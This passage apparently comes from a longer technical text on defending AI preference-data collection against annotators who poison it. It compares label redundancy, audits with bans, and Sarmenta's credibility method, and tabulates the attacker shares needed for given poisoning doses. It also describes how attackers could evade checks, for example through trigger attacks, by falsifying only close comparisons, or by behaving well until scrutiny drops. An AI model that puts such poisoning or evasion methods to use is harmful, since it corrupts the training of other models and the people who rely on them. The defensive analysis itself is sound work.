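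A developer could label 300,000 comparisons once each for the price of labeling 100,000 comparisons three times each. Researchers have studied this choice mostly for annotators who make honest mistakes.

Sheng, Provost and Ipeirotis (2008), in *Get Another Label?*, trained simple classifiers on 12 datasets after randomly flipping some of the labels. They found that whether to relabel existing items or label new ones depends on label accuracy, how much data the developer has, and the cost of obtaining an unlabeled item. If an unlabeled item costs ρ times as much as a label, an item with k labels costs as much as ρ + k labels. When ρ was 3 and labels were only 60% accurate, five labels per item gave better models for the money than one label per item on 11 of the 12 datasets and tied on the other. When unlabeled items were free and labels were 80% accurate, labeling new items was the better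 use of money in the case they show, which started from 50 examples.

The same formula gives the cost of redundancy in preference data. If the prompt and its two answers cost almost nothing, collecting three labels instead of one roughly triples the cost per comparison. If a specialist writes the prompt for three times the price of a label, the cost rises from four times the price of a label to six, a 50% increase.

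Sheng and colleagues got better results by choosing which items to relabel than by spreading extra labels evenly. They gave every item three labels, then bought more for those where the existing labels left the most doubt and a set of trained models also gave uncertain predictions. With 60% accurate labels, the final models averaged 79.5% accuracy, compared with 73.7% when the extra labels were spread evenly.

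Khetan, Lipton and Anandkumar (2017), in *Learning From Noisy Singly-labeled Data*, make a stronger case for labeling each item once. Their method trains a model on the raw labels and treats its predictions as provisional answers. It estimates each worker's accuracy from how often that worker disagrees with the predictions, then trains the model again with less weight on labels from unreliable workers. With a fixed number of labels, their upper limit on the model's extra error is proportional to

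√k / (1 − 2u)

Here u is the average weight the method still gives to the wrong answer after considering all k labels. With one label per item from workers of accuracy p, u is 2p(1 − p). More labels per item reduce u but increase √k, which reflects the model seeing fewer items. One label per item is best when workers are at least 82.5% accurate. At 75%, the expression is 4.0 for one label and about 3.3 for three, so three labels are better in theory.

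In their experiments, one label per item did best even with much worse workers. In one experiment, about four-fifths of the 100 simulated workers labeled images at random. They got the same result with 1.2 million simulated labels on a larger image collection, and with real workers' labels on a third collection.

Studies of test data differ on whether to collect more ratings per item or to rate more items. Homan, Korn and colleagues (2024) simulated comparisons between two models, using patterns from real human ratings, in *How Many Ratings per Item are Necessary for Reliable Significance Testing?* They found that five to ten ratings per item were often too few to establish reliably which model was better, and that for a fixed budget, as many as 100 ratings on each of fewer items could give more reproducible results. They report that Pandita and colleagues extended the question to categorical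 labels in 2025. By contrast, *Finding Replicable Human Evaluations via Stable Ranking Probability* (2024) found that rating n documents once gave more stable results than rating half as many twice. It measured reliability differently from Homan, Korn and colleagues, and tested only one and two ratings per item.

*Partial-Revelation Panel Forecasting* (2026) measured how much each extra vote on an item improved predictions in three collections of conversations labeled for emotion. The first extra vote improved them 2.6 to 3.1 times as much as the second. In a simulation with fixed budgets, spreading votes over more items beat concentrating them in all 15 settings, significantly in 14. The paper presents these as findings about its own datasets, not as a general rule.

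### What an attacker changes

None of these studies includes an annotator who chooses which items to falsify. Sheng and colleagues call label accuracy below 50% an adversarial setting, in which more labels make the result worse. But they mean that every labeler is usually wrong, not that there are a few saboteurs among honest labelers.

Labeling more items dilutes random errors, which push the model in different directions, but it doesn't dilute an attack by the same annotators. With one label on each of 300,000 comparisons, the 20 attackers still supply 2% of the data, and the number of poisoned items rises from 2,000 to 6,000. Three labels on each of 100,000 comparisons cut the poisoned share to 0.11%, if honest annotators always agree.

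The advice for honest mistakes is therefore almost the opposite of the advice for attackers. Extra labels do most to correct honest mistakes when annotators are inaccurate, and Khetan and colleagues recommend a single label above 82.5% accuracy. Against attackers, three labels help only when honest annotators are more than about 79% accurate, and they help more as that accuracy rises. A developer with very reliable annotators may decide that extra labels are wasteful, even though they protect most against attackers in that case.

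Khetan and colleagues' method of judging workers is also vulnerable to deliberate attacks, because it depends on the trained model's predictions differing from false labels. In a trigger attack, every example containing the trigger comes from the attackers, so the model may learn their false labels. Its predictions would then match those labels, and the attackers would appear reliable.

Buying extra labels only where existing ones conflict works well against attackers, provided honest annotators usually agree. In the running example, about 5,900 comparisons would have split votes after three labels. Adding two more labels to each of these would reduce the number of captured items from 113 to 7. Labeling every comparison five times would achieve the same reduction, but this approach would average only 3.12 labels per comparison. If honest annotators were only 75% accurate, more than half of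 all comparisons would be split, the average would rise to about 4.1, and the attackers would keep most of their influence.

### Checking only until a result is credible

Sarmenta developed a method for deciding how much to check each result in volunteer computing. The system estimates the probability that a result is right, which he calls its credibility, from how many workers gave the same result and how many spot-checks those workers have passed. It keeps giving the work to other workers and continues its spot-checks until the result's credibility reaches a chosen threshold, then accepts the result. On average, the error rate cannot exceed one minus the threshold.

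In the running example, a label from an unknown annotator has a credibility of 98%, because 2% of annotators are attackers. Sarmenta's limit on what an attacker can get past an audit implies that after c passed checks, this rises to about

1 − f / ((1 − f) × c × e)

Five passed checks give 99.85%. If two annotators with credibilities a and b independently choose the same answer, Bayes' rule gives a combined credibility of

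ab / (ab + (1 − a)(1 − b))

Two matching labels from unknown annotators therefore have a credibility of 99.96%.

These formulas show when a second label is worth buying. For a threshold of 99.8%, which limits the leak rate to 0.2%, five passed checks per annotator are enough and no comparison needs a second label. For 99.9%, the developer can check eight items per annotator, which adds only 1.5% to the cost at r = 0.5. For 99.995%, checking all 100 of an annotator's items would not be enough by this formula, but it would be enough to have two matching labels from annotators who have each passed five checks. These figures assume that checks are perfect and that honest annotators make no mistakes. If d is 0.5, the developer needs twice as many checks.

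Sarmenta tested the combined method in simulations with 200 workers and ten batches of 10,000 pieces of work, repeating each setting 100 times. When 20% of the workers were saboteurs and the target was one error in a million results, the method required about three times the basic amount of work, compared with more than 32 times for voting alone. The combined method needs fewer votes because it expels saboteurs, which voting alone never does. A version that also used votes as spot-checks required just over 2.5 times the basic amount, even without permanent bans.

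The saving would be much smaller for preference comparisons. If honest annotators are 75% accurate, each extra vote for an answer only triples the odds that it is right, so reaching 99% confidence takes a lead of five votes and about ten labels on average. If they are 95% accurate, a lead of two is enough and takes 2.2 labels on average. If honest annotators are evenly divided, a lead of five takes 25 labels on average, and chance decides which answer gets it.

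A developer can avoid this by applying the threshold to the annotator's honesty instead of the label's correctness, and leaving honest disagreements in the data. The checks would then need comparisons with clear answers, so an attacker who falsifies only close comparisons could still pass. The developer should also sample checks from all of an annotator's work before accepting any of it. If passing early checks reduced later scrutiny, attackers would behave well until the scrutiny dropped.

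### How many attackers each design can withstand

Some designs require more attackers than others to poison the same amount of data. With three-way voting and honest annotators who always agree, attackers must make up 5.9% of annotators to capture 1% of the items, and 13.5% to capture 5%.

Attackers need far fewer people when honest annotators make mistakes. A label is then wrong with probability w = 1 − p + fp, and the majority of three is wrong with probability 3w² − 2w³. Subtracting its value at f = 0 gives the share of wrong labels that attackers add, which is the dose in the last three rows of the table. The audit rows use Sarmenta's limit with 100 items per annotator, lasting bans and no honest mistakes.

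| Design | Malicious share for a 0.5% dose | For a 1% dose | For a 5% dose |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, no checks | 0.5% | 1% | 5% |
| Full review, d = 0.5 | 1% | 2% | 10% |
| 5% audit with bans, d = 0.5 | 3.3% | 6.4% | 25% |
| 5% audit with bans, d = 1 | 6.4% | 12% | 40% |
| Three labels, honest annotators always agree | 4.1% | 5.9% | 13.5% |
| Three labels, honest accuracy 0.95 | 1.6% | 2.9% | 10% |
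| Three labels, honest accuracy 0.85 | 0.8% | 1.5% | 6.7% |
| Three labels, honest accuracy 0.75 | 0.6% | 1.2% | 5.6% |

The 20 attackers in the running example, who make up 2% of the workforce, can deliver a 0.5% dose when each item gets three labels, even if honest annotators are 95% accurate. Both audit designs keep the dose below 0.5%, but only if d is above about 0.3.

Since accuracy and d both depend on the kind of item, a developer can buy different protection for different parts of the data. Auditing every annotator is cheap enough to do for all of it. Extra labels help most on comparisons with clear answers, such as whether a reply helps someone build a weapon, and on platforms where banned people can easily return. Demonstrations need a reviewer to read the text, and since each demonstration costs $100, it may be justified to review all of them at $50 each. On contested comparisons,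 three votes or a few audit checks offer little protection. The developer can pay for many more labels on these comparisons, have trusted staff decide the ones that concern safety, or leave contested comparisons out of training.
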